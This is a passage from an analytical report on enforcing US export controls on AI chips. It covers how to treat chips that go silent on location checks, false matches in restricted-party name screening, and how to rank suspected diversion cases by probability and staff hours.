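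Non-enrollment is weak evidence of diversion unless the holder was able and required to enroll. Nvidia's location software was optional at first, and before the software's release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia was still looking into support for the older Hopper and Ampere models. An H100 (a Hopper chip) could have been missing from the system because the software didn't run on it. Some owners may also have distrusted the software. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether such features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, and a bank in Singapore could have the same worry.

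A server builder could make non-enrollment more informative by having each chip answer one check at the factory. That would rule out a faulty key as the reason for later silence. Nvidia or the server builder could also ship large orders in batches and release each batch only after most of the previous one had enrolled. An honest buyer with a slow construction schedule would lose little, because it couldn't have used the next batch yet.

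### The case for a presumption

The holder can usually settle the matter more cheaply than anyone else. It can send a technician to reconnect the server and have the chip sign a reply, while BIS would have to send an official to Malaysia. Proposals for location checks often rely on this advantage. CNAS's 2025 paper on chip smuggling recommended software that owners could use to prove that a chip is not in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such features could make compliance easier by helping owners show that their chips have not been diverted to restricted users.

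The argument from incentives is stronger still. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can let it answer location pings and get caught, pay for a way to fake the response delay of a chip in Malaysia, or pull out the network cable. If silence has no consequences, pulling the cable is the obvious choice. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025), an essay against the bill, objects that pings can be disabled "with relative ease". That is true, but it is also a good reason to penalize silence.

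*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the value of location checks. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's researchers, says in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that the checks help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. If chips could go silent without consequence, smugglers could avoid most of the added expense.

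A presumption would probably also make silence more informative, because lawful holders would take more care to keep their chips reporting. If the share of lawful chips that go silent for 30 days fell from 2 to 0.5 percent, the probability that a chip silent for that long had been diverted would rise from 18 to 47 percent. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, wants location verification to become standard practice, and a missing reply would stand out more if nearly all chips replied.

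Opponents can answer that smugglers would adapt too. If half of the diverted chips that now go silent sent fake replies instead, the 47 percent would drop to 31 percent, and the monitor would mistake the chips sending fake replies for lawful ones. But faking a reply from Malaysia within a few milliseconds is much harder than staying silent, so a rule that forced smugglers to try it would still achieve something.

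### The case against it

Chips at some lawful sites can't respond to location checks. A military contractor whose servers have no outside connection would be under permanent suspicion for following its own security rules. Supporters reply that such a site can register as offline and accept audits, which Huizenga's amendment allows. But a smuggler can register as offline too, so the exemption is safe only if somebody carries out the audits and the holder doesn't learn the date early enough to prepare. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones.

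An honest company might also leave expensive chips switched off for a month. The Vanguard USA reports that nearly 60 percent of the GPUs that the security firm Lava found on open monitoring pages were doing no work when it looked. Idle chips can still answer a ping, and Lava warned that its snapshot doesn't represent the whole industry, but the finding suggests that a holder could turn off some chips without losing much business.

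Chips can also go silent through no fault of the holder. The landlord's firewall may block the landmark server, or the chipmaker may let a certificate expire, and the holder may not know that anything is wrong. Starting the clock only when the holder receives a notice, and stopping it during any shared fault, would address most of this objection. A holder that can't get its servers online in time, perhaps because it is waiting for parts, can still show the servers to an inspector.

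The most serious objection is that the presumption would penalize companies without proof. Hoefer argues that responsible firms would have to spend time and money reporting false positives while smuggling networks carried on. With the assumed figures, a presumption that took effect after 30 days of silence would be wrong for 82 percent of the chips it covered. If it took effect only after an unanswered letter, it would still be wrong for 31 percent.

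Supporters can reply that the consequence could be a hold on the next shipment, rather than a fine, until the holder proves where its chips are. A hold might hurt a young cloud company more than a fine if its loans depend on that shipment, so the holder needs a quick way to end it. With that protection, a presumption that affects only future supply seems justified after an unanswered inquiry, and a duty to explain seems justified even earlier. Silence alone does not seem enough to justify a fine for diversion.

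### Red flags in export law

US export rules already set out how sellers must treat suspicious facts that fall short of proof. As Avellar and Grunewald note, a seller's liability for a later resale depends on "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness that the resale is highly probable. Investigators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others.

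BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, called red flags. One is a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance, which is fairly similar to refusing to run location software. A seller who sees a red flag has to inquire, and if the answers don't resolve the concern, BIS advises the seller to refrain from the sale or bring the matter to the agency.

A silent chip fits this scheme well. An 18 percent probability of diversion is hard to describe as high, but it is a good reason to ask the customer about the chip. If the customer doesn't answer, the seller is closer to knowledge, and sending that customer another 2,000 GPUs would be risky. A chipmaker that stopped looking at its lists of silent chips to avoid having to ask would be doing what the guidance calls self-blinding.

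The scheme supports suspicion and a duty to inquire, but not a presumption against the holder. It governs what the seller does next and doesn't require the customer to prove anything. Foreign resellers are also liable under US export rules, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but BIS still has to prove that they broke the law.

### End-use checks that a government blocks

A closer precedent is the policy on end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign company to confirm that it has the controlled goods and uses them as declared. The officials need the host government's cooperation, and China had delayed many checks. On 7 October 2022, Matthew Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at the Commerce Department, set deadlines in a policy memo. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would start the process of adding the company to its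 Unverified List. If the government still prevented the check for 60 days after the listing, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

A company on the Unverified List can't receive goods under license exceptions, and it has to sign a statement before suppliers can send it controlled goods that need no license. The Entity List is harsher, because suppliers need a license that BIS often refuses. In these cases, BIS only has to show that it couldn't check, not that the company diverted anything.

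BIS put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List on the day of the memo. By mid-December it had removed about 25 Chinese organizations after officials completed their checks, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. The threat seems to have worked on the Chinese government, but it had little chance of working on the Russian government because Russian companies already faced heavy sanctions.

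Under this policy, a company bears the consequences of uncertainty even if its own government blocked the inspection. That is a stronger precedent than supporters of a presumption need, and it is rather worrying that a company that wanted an inspection could still end up on a blacklist. A rule on silent chips should copy the policy's limits. The listings restrict future trade and are not fines for past diversion. The clock also starts with a specific request that somebody then blocks, whereas a chip may miss a ping without anyone intending it. BIS set the deadlines in a memo, so it can change them without going to Congress.

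### Ships that switch off their tracking signal

Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Ships that carry sanctioned oil often switch it off. In May 2020 the State Department, the Treasury and the Coast Guard issued joint guidance that listed switching off AIS among the signs of sanctions evasion and advised shipowners, insurers and banks to look into gaps in a ship's AIS record. The agencies also acknowledged that crews sometimes have safety reasons to switch off the signal and that reception can be poor. They did not tell anyone to presume that a ship with a gap had broken sanctions.

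Research on fishing boats supports that caution, because it suggests that even a deliberate silence can have a lawful reason. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) found over 55,000 gaps in AIS tracking signals between 2017 and 2019 that appeared deliberate and hid up to 6 percent of the vessels' activity. It counted only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in places where satellites normally receive the signal well. Some crews were probably hiding unauthorized fishing or transfers of catch. Others seem to have been hiding from pirates, or from competitors who might follow them to a good fishing ground.

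Welch and colleagues discarded gaps in areas of poor reception before looking for motives. A monitor should likewise check whether neighboring chips still respond before looking for a motive behind one chip's silence. International guidelines allow a captain to switch off a ship's signal if the captain believes it endangers the ship, but the captain should record the action and the reason in the logbook. A data center does much the same when it gives notice before disconnecting a rack.

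Chips are harder to follow than ships, though. A satellite can photograph a ship that has stopped transmitting, but it can't see a GPU inside a building. Ships also have a legal duty to transmit, so an unexplained gap is already a breach. Most chip holders have no such duty yet, and would need one before a chip's silence could have the same legal weight.

### A timetable for silent chips

Export licenses are the obvious place to put that duty. BIS set a partial precedent with an authorization for foreign data-center companies. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants had to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and BIS named delay-based checks as one way to do so. The authorization was part of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which was no longer in effect by May 2025. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*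 reports that new BIS rules require licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. As a condition of these licenses, BIS could require holders to answer location checks or explain why they can't. It could then penalize a company that ignored the condition for violating its license, without claiming that the chips were in China.

The timetable below assumes such a condition. The two 60-day periods come from the 2022 policy, and the other dates are judgments.

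| Day of silence | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The monitor opens a case | Three missed daily checks and no sign of a shared fault |
| 7 | The monitor notifies the holder | A list of the chips and a named contact who confirms receipt |
| 30 | The holder's explanation is due | A license condition that creates the duty, and evidence that somebody else can confirm |
| 45 | Sellers hold new shipments to the holder | No adequate explanation, and approval by a second reviewer |
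| 60 | BIS requests an end-use check | An official who can go, and a specific site and list of chips |
| 120 | BIS starts an Unverified List listing | Sixty days in which the holder or its government prevents the check |
| 60 days after that listing | BIS considers the Entity List | Continued obstruction |
| No fixed day | BIS seeks a penalty for diversion | Evidence of where the chips went |

The clock pauses during a confirmed outage. For a chip that has never enrolled, it starts on the planned installation date or six months after delivery, whichever comes first, unless an inspector has seen the chip in storage. BIS can move faster when the base rate of diversion is high. If the base rate is 5 percent, there is a 70 percent probability that a chip has been diverted after 30 days of silence alone. A letter might then only warn a smuggler to prepare, so a visit at short notice makes more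 sense.

A signed reply from the right area should end a hold within a few days, even though location checks are precise only to about 20 km at best. That figure comes from El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on IEEE Spectrum's reporting and CSET's analysis. The article also describes "sovereignty certificates", signed records of where a device was at a given moment, which the company Lucid Computing is developing. A certificate from before the silence would help investigators work out when a chip disappeared, but it wouldn't rebut the presumption of diversion, since the chip could have left the next day.

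Under the timetable, inspectors visit only when a case is still open after two months, which fits CSET's recommendation of a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Those inspections would still draw on the same few BIS officials. If none are available, the process should stop at the hold, so that a company isn't put on the Unverified List because BIS had no one to send.

The eight chips in the server that went missing in the move near Kuala Lumpur stayed silent while 245 other servers came back, so their chance of diversion is about 23 percent before anyone questions the company. If the company answers every letter and admits that it can't find the server, which may have been stolen, it has met its duty to explain. But it hasn't shown where the chips are, so under these rules, from day 45, its next order has to wait until an inspector has confirmed that the rest of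 its chips are in place. BIS could fine the company if its license required it to keep track of every chip, but to fine it for diversion, BIS would first have to find out where the server went.

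## False matches when customers are screened against restricted-party lists

Before shipping another order to the company near Kuala Lumpur, an exporter has to check whether the company or anyone else in the deal is on a US government list of restricted parties. Software does most of this checking by comparing names, and it often flags the wrong company. A false match is a customer whose name resembles a listed name but who is not the listed party.

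### The lists

| List | Kept by | What a true match means |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | The sale needs a license, which BIS often refuses |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Certain goods need a license |
| Unverified List | BIS | No license exceptions, and a signed statement before some other sales |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | The party may not take part in exports under US rules |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | Americans must freeze the party's property and generally can't deal with it |

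The government combines these and a few others in the Consolidated Screening List, which anyone can search online for free. An Entity List entry usually gives a name, known aliases and an address, but no company registration number, so screening has to start from the name.

### How software compares names

An exact comparison misses a customer that writes "Limited" where the list has "Ltd". Most software therefore cleans up both names first by removing punctuation and capital letters and expanding abbreviations. It then scores how similar they are. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, describe the common methods. Edit distance counts the single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. One way to turn the count into a score is

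score = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer name)

Token sort puts the words in each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so word order doesn't affect the score. Jaro-Winkler scores two names on the characters they share in similar positions and adds to the score when the names begin alike. This suits surnames, but Chinese company names usually begin with a city or province, so the added score reflects a match on the least informative word.

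Phonetic methods such as Soundex compare how names sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter and codes the next few consonants as digits. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is the Treasury agency that keeps the SDN List. An archived page for its *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes a combination of Jaro-Winkler and Soundex. The user sets a minimum score, and a lower minimum returns more names.

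### One Chinese name at several thresholds

Suppose BIS has listed Shenzhen Xingchen Technology, an invented company ("Xingchen", 星辰, means "stars"). Eight customers have similar names, and four of them are really the listed company. The software removes "Co., Ltd." from each name and then scores it with the formula above.

| Customer's name | Who it is | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Xingchen Technology | Another company, with different Chinese characters | 0 | 100 |
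| Shenzhen Xing Chen Technology | The listed company, with an added space | 1 | 96.6 |
| Shenzhen Xincheng Technology | Another company | 2 | 92.9 |
| Shenzhen Hsing Chen Technology | The listed company, in an older romanization | 3 | 90.0 |
| Shenzhen Dingsheng Technology | Another company | 3 | 89.7 |
| Shenzhen Xinchuang Technology | Another company | 4 | 86.2 |
| Shenzhen Sing San Technology | The listed company, in a Cantonese spelling | 4 | 85.7 |
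| Shenzhen Stars Technology | The listed company, in translation | 8 | 71.4 |

A threshold of 95 flags one of the four true matches and one innocent company. A threshold of 90 flags two of each, and 85 flags three true matches and four innocent companies. Flagging the fourth true match, a translated name, requires a threshold of 71, which also flags every company named "Shenzhen [word] Technology" where the word has up to eight letters.

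Ignoring "Shenzhen" and "Technology" lowers most of the scores but leaves the names in the same order, so it doesn't help separate the two groups. Soundex does worse here. It gives two different companies, Xingchen and Xincheng, the same code, X525, and gives Hsing H252 because it starts with H.

Better data helps more than a better threshold. If the list entry includes "Hsing Chen", "Sing San" and "Stars" as aliases, an exact comparison finds all three. The two names in the first row can only be told apart in Chinese characters, because romanization drops the only difference between them.

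### Measured error rates

No exporter appears to have published a false-match rate, so the best figures come from tests of sanctions screening for banks. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) screened 12,200 invented customers against 7,103 people on the British and EU sanctions lists, using a threshold of 85. The screen flagged 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, or about 15 percent of the innocent ones. Huyut had given many of those customers the same names as listed people, or similar ones, to make the test harder, so a real bank should see a lower rate.

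The same screen found every listed person whose name or alias matched exactly, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names were spelled the Turkish way. Dismissing anyone whose date of birth clearly conflicted with the list cut the number of innocent customers flagged from 135.5 to 24.4 per 1,000. Companies have no date of birth, and the nearest equivalent, a registration number, is usually missing from the Entity List.

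Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, tested the matching software of OpenSanctions, an organization that merges public sanctions lists and company records. The software recognized 99.4 percent of the pairs of records that described the same person, company or other entity, but it also wrongly matched about 62 percent of the pairs that described different ones. Its precision, the share of its matches that were correct, was 84.5 percent. That figure depends on an unusual sample in which about 77 percent of the pairs were true matches. If only one pair in 100 were a true match, which might be closer to an exporter's experience, precision would be 1.6 percent. These were hard cases, though, because an earlier step had removed the obviously different pairs, and OpenSanctions sets its matching threshold low on purpose.

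Only Allen and Hatfield focused on organizations. They built 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches, from 260 organization names and 429 street addresses. On average, the traditional methods scored misspellings of a listed name about the same as different names that looked like it. Large language models (LLMs) produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best traditional method and found 11 percent more true ones, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. The LLMs took nearly half a second per comparison, which is far too slow for checking every payment, but a chip exporter with a few new customers a day could use them on close cases.

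That result may not hold for Chinese names. The test covered ten Western countries, and Allen and Hatfield warn that cleaning up names is less reliable when the names come from Chinese, Russian or Arabic. In Huyut's test, three LLMs reduced the number of innocent customers flagged to between 0.6 and 16.9 per 1,000, but they also dismissed about 2 percent of the listed people whom the screen had found. The simple date rule dismissed none, once Huyut set aside 21 faulty test cases. An exporter could reasonably let an LLM sort the matches, but a person should check the ones it dismisses.

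Vendors publish more impressive numbers. Verifex claims in *How we built a sanctions screening API* that 90 to 95 percent of screening alerts are false, and that its own product scored 100 percent on a Federal Reserve benchmark where GPT-4o had scored 98.95 percent. That GPT-4o score comes from Smith and colleagues, who don't work for the Federal Reserve. Allen and Hatfield used GPT-4o only to help write their test names. The 90 to 95 percent figure is plausible, since nearly all customers are innocent, but it comes from a company that sells a product to reduce false alerts.

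### Clearing a match

An analyst clears a match by finding a difference that a spelling variation can't explain. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* recommends some hands-on research first, because software flags parties that have nothing to do with OFAC's targets. Under this guidance, the analyst dismisses a match if one party is a person and the other is a company or ship, or if only one of several names matches, such as a surname. Otherwise the analyst compares the whole list entry with everything known about the customer, and asks for more information if too much is missing.

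The rule of dismissing an alert when only one name matches is risky when applied to companies. "Xingchen Logistics (Hong Kong)" shares just one word with the listed company, but it could well be a subsidiary.

For the first customer in the table, the analyst would ask for a copy of its Chinese business license, which shows its name in Chinese characters and its 18-digit-or-letter registration code. The Entity List probably won't have the listed company's code, so the analyst would look it up in China's public register, using the listed address to find the right company. If the codes differ, the customer and the listed company are separate legal entities.

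A different address is weaker evidence that the customer is not the listed party, because companies move and list entries go out of date. A different line of business is weaker still, because a customer can easily declare a new one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use of the chips with its known business, but they rate the effectiveness of this check as low. The analyst also has to identify the customer's owners, because a separate legal entity can still belong to the listed company.

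The analyst should record enough for a colleague to repeat the decision, including the list entry and the date of the list, the identifiers compared, copies of the documents, the reason for clearing the match, and the analyst's name. Smith and colleagues describe a similar practice at OpenSanctions, where the system logs each judgment under a permanent identifier and analysts can revisit the judgment when new evidence arrives.

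### Lists of cleared names

Screening software would flag the same innocent customer at every order if it had no record of past decisions. Companies therefore keep a "false hit list" of cleared names, and the software suppresses further alerts for them. OFAC accepts the practice, but the list can become outdated.

Marshall and Ilsley Bank had a customer with "Persian" in its name that imported Iranian carpets, which was legal at the time under a general license. The bank put the customer on its false hit list. OFAC later revoked the license, but the customer stayed on the list, and in 2011 the bank sent more than $67,000 in transfers for it, according to Steptoe's *OFAC Finding of Sanctions Violation Prompts Guidance on False Hit Lists*. In 2015 OFAC issued a finding of violation against BMO Harris, which had taken over the bank.

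OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, issued the same day, recommends regular reviews by compliance staff and updates when the rules change. A new or changed list entry that resembles a cleared name should raise an alert again, as should a meaningful change in a direct customer's ownership, address or business. It also makes sense to clear a customer only against the particular entry it matched, because proof that a company is not Shenzhen Xingchen doesn't rule out a match with a company that BIS lists later.

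### Restricted through its owners

BIS restrictions traditionally applied only to the listed company, so a legally separate subsidiary could buy what its parent could not. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some listed companies formed affiliates to trade under other names. The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extends the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties.

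The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two Entity List companies that own 30 and 20 percent of another company, which together reach the 50 percent threshold. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of B and B owns half of C, the rule covers C, even though the listed company's indirect share of C is only 25 percent. If the listed company owns 49 percent of B and has no other link to C, the rule covers neither B nor C, even if the listed company appoints B's whole board. The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parts of the SDN List, but not to those on the Unverified List or under denial orders.

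The rule was not in force in early December 2026. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule's text hasn't changed, so the restrictions return after that date unless BIS acts again. That decision probably depends more on the trade talks than on export policy.

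Lawyers disagree about whether the suspension covers Red Flag 29, which the rule added for exporters that know a listed party owns part of a customer but can't tell how much. Such an exporter has to determine the ownership share, get a license or confirm that an exception applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) states that this duty continues during the suspension. But the firm also lists Part 732, where BIS publishes its red flags, among the parts that the suspension amends. The flag may well be on hold too, though checking is still safer.

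The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced chips than for most goods. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the chip controls already cover companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, whether or not they are on a restricted-party list. The controls therefore apply to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company even if the subsidiary isn't listed. The affiliates rule would add cases such as a Singapore company with no Chinese parent in which two listed companies hold 30 and 20 percent.

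The November 2026 chip rule also calls for checks beyond the direct buyer's name. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects an exporter to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its own customers, including whether Chinese owners control them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before the sale.

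### What screening adds to a location alert

A confirmed match can matter more than the location alert that prompted the screening. If the company running the chips is on the Entity List and the export authorization doesn't allow it to have them, the chips have been diverted even if they pass every location check.

An unresolved match is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 10 percent of companies holding diverted chips match a listed name, compared with 5 percent of lawful holders. A match then doubles the odds of diversion. If an alert has a 7.4 percent chance of being real, as in the middle row of the earlier forecast, a match raises that chance to about 14 percent. Together with other evidence, that may justify reviewing the case sooner, but not an accusation.

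Clearing the match removes that increase. It shows that the holder is not the listed company it matched, but doesn't explain why the chip is silent or in the wrong place. The analyst should check the date of the clearance, because the holder may have changed owners since the sale.

With the same assumed figures, finding no match lowers the chance of diversion only from 7.4 to 7.0 percent. Most diverters would pass a name screen, especially if they use a new shell company, a business that exists mainly on paper. BIS can't list a company it doesn't know about, and whoever sets up the shell can search the Consolidated Screening List before choosing a name. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed, for example, only after the company had imported its Nvidia chips.

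Checking a customer's owners can expose some shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend searching corporate filings for hidden links to listed companies before export, but note that this can't replace continuing monitoring afterward. Checking addresses can also help, because registering another company is cheaper than renting another office. In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, without naming any company, after finding that shell companies used them. But thousands of lawful small companies also share registered offices, so screening by address also produces false matches.

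## Ranking cases with trade and customer data

Besides a name match, facts from customs filings, company registers and electricity contracts can move a case up or down an investigator's list. The monitor has to combine these facts with the location alert and then decide which cases deserve its limited staff hours.

### From an alert to a place in the queue

The monitor can build the ranking in five steps:

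1. *Identify the chips.* The monitor looks up each chip's owner, site and license in the register and groups related alerts into one case.
2. *Add customer records.* These include the order, the declared use, the company's age and owners, and the power supply at the site.
3. *Add trade records.* Shipments into and out of the customer's country may show where similar hardware went next.
4. *Estimate the probability of diversion.* The monitor starts from the base rate for that kind of customer, then updates it for the alert and for each further fact.
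5. *Estimate the staff hours* that the next check would take, and rank the cases.

Trade records are the hardest to attach to a case. A customs filing usually gives a product description, a value and two company names, but doesn't identify the chips, so the monitor has to match on names and dates, which can produce false matches.

Suppose an alert has a 7.4 percent chance of being real, as in the middle row of the earlier forecast, or odds of 1 to 12.5. An analyst then finds that the customer has been sending servers on to Hong Kong. If diverters are three times as likely as lawful holders to do this, the odds rise to 3 to 12.5, a probability of 19 percent.

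The ranking formula is

priority = n × p / h

where n is the number of chips in the case, p is the probability that someone has diverted them, and h is the number of staff hours needed to find out. The result is the expected number of diverted chips found per hour.

| Chips | Probability of diversion | Expected diverted chips | Staff hours | Expected diverted chips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
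| 500 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 10 | 0.48 |

The likeliest case comes last. If the monitor has 60 hours, it can check the two larger cases and expect to find 200 diverted chips. If it started with the likeliest case instead, it would spend 10 hours on 8 chips and 20 on the 500, and wouldn't have enough time left for the 2,000. It would then expect to find about 105. ("Expected" means the average over many similar cases. Any one case may turn out to be all diverted or all lawful.)

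The order depends on rough guesses. If the probability of diversion in the 2,000-chip case were 10 percent instead of 5, that case would tie for first place. The 8-chip case would stay last even if diversion were certain, because 8 chips in 10 hours is 0.8 per hour. But if a single email could settle it in under an hour, it would go to the top. The estimated hours should therefore cover only the next useful step, and the monitor should rank the case again afterward.

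The formula also assumes that the check will be conclusive. If a third of visits to a country fail because nobody lets the inspectors in, the priority of cases there should drop by a third. A monitor that cares more about computing power than the number of chips can count H100-equivalents instead.

A smuggler who takes eight chips at a time would always rank low. The monitor should reserve some hours for small cases with a high probability of smuggling, even though it will find fewer chips in those hours.

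### One route, two explanations

Trade records can show that a customer's hardware was shipped onward, but they often don't show why. In its September 2026 report, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, and a chip may lawfully make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a data center. A shipment record from Taiwan to Vietnam is therefore consistent with both routine testing and the first leg of a smuggling route.

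The second leg of a route is more informative than the first. Suppose 100 consignments go from Taiwan to Vietnam and smugglers are behind five of them. The first leg looks the same for all 100, so each has a 5 percent chance of being smuggled. If all five smuggled consignments and one lawful one then go to Hong Kong, each of those six has an 83 percent chance of being smuggled.

An analyst can also ask the testing plant for its work order and compare the number of chips that arrived with the number that left. The type of goods helps too, because chip testing is a less convincing explanation for a shipment of finished servers than for one of loose chips. In an earlier investigation with *The New York Times*, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing whole data-center servers from Taiwan, marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips.

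Tom's Hardware reports that two companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the Hong Kong end of the trade. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. If that day is part of the $13.4 million total, one importer accounts for about two-thirds of it, and the total is a poor measure of how widely smugglers use the route. Some of the expensive shipments had round declared values and no recorded weight, freight or insurance. These records are suspicious, but clerical carelessness could also explain the gaps.

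All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, had already traced six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies. Etron Vietnam sent 8 A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October 2024 to Elb International in Hong Kong, apparently the same importer that C4ADS found. Both reports relied on trade data from overlapping years and may have counted some of the same shipments, so a monitor that raised the odds once for each report could be counting the same evidence twice.

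Import totals can also turn into claims of smuggling as people repeat them. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's imports from 2022 to 2025 totaled $4.6 billion. Tom's Hardware describes the same sum as chips "migrating to China", which C4ADS's summary does not claim.

### What customer records can show

BIS listed 11 red flags for advanced chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It wrote them for sellers deciding whether to ship, but most can also help rank an alert after delivery.

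*Company age.* One red flag is a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began. Another is a customer that did receive them but has bought significantly more since. Almost every company that has joined the AI boom fits one of these descriptions, so neither flag does much to distinguish smugglers from ordinary cloud companies. A founding date is more useful when combined with other facts, such as a large first order from a company with almost no online presence.

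BIS advises sellers to find out whether a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Share registers can show this, but they may miss influence that comes through debt. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that in 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. BIS put Apex on the Entity List in November 2026. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. A loan gives the lender some power over the borrower, but lenders sometimes finance smugglers without knowing it.

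*Order size and line of business.* Fortune (2026) reports on a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake real-estate company in Tampa as a front and sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia in about four months. A real-estate company that orders 400 GPUs should be asked why, but property developers do build data centers. BIS also flags orders that list a freight forwarder, mail center or bank as the final recipient, though this may only mean that someone entered the shipping agent in the wrong field on the form.

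*Site power.* BIS treats it as a red flag if a data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. Suppose an eight-GPU server needs 10 kilowatts, plus 3 for cooling and other equipment. An order of 2,000 GPUs fills 250 servers and needs 3.25 megawatts. If the site can supply only 1.3 megawatts, it can run 100 servers, and the other 1,200 GPUs must be idle or somewhere else, perhaps in a warehouse while the owner waits for a new power line. Enough power doesn't prove that the chips are there, since the owner could rent a suitable hall and leave it half empty.

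BIS separately recommends more scrutiny for data centers above 10 megawatts, which is roughly 6,000 GPUs on the same assumptions. BIS chose this threshold out of concern that large sites could train AI models for Chinese companies, so a site below it isn't necessarily a low smuggling risk.

*Resale history.* Serial numbers can connect a machine found in China to its maker. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg entered the Shanghai rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had built it. The database didn't name the buyer, and Gigabyte initially refused to. Such a rack often passes through several owners, any of whom may have sold it in good faith.

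What other suppliers know about a customer can also help rank cases. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, Aperia bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips that reportedly ended up with a company in Shanghai. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing. If other suppliers had learned Dell's reason, they could have moved Aperia's cases up their lists. But suppliers also drop customers over unpaid bills, so the monitor needs to know why a supplier stopped selling.

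Shipment dates in these records also matter, because the US did not restrict H800 exports to China until 2023. An H800 that arrived earlier may be there lawfully.

### Scorecards and statistical models

A scorecard assigns points to each finding and adds them up. If each point doubles the odds of diversion, the score can be converted into a probability. A case that starts at a 5 percent probability has odds of 1 to 19. Three points raise the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 percent.

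Analysts can build a scorecard before they have any data, and a customer can see which fact counted against it. The scorecard's weakness is double counting. A two-year-old startup may have a thin website and a virtual office simply because it is new. One point for being new would give the case a probability of 10 percent, but a point for each of the three facts would give it 30 percent and triple its priority.

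A statistical model can reduce that error by estimating all the weights together. The usual choice is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if a finding is present and 0 if it isn't. Each b is how much the finding adds to the logarithm of the odds, so a value of 0.69 doubles the odds. If new companies usually have thin websites, the model can estimate how much a thin website adds beyond what the company's age adds.

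Finding enough confirmed cases to train the model is difficult. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten confirmed diversions for each input, so a model using all 11 of BIS's red flags would need 110, far more than the roughly half-dozen US prosecutions to date. A monitor could get more records by splitting those cases into individual shipments, but shipments in one scheme resemble each other, so they would add little information about other smugglers.

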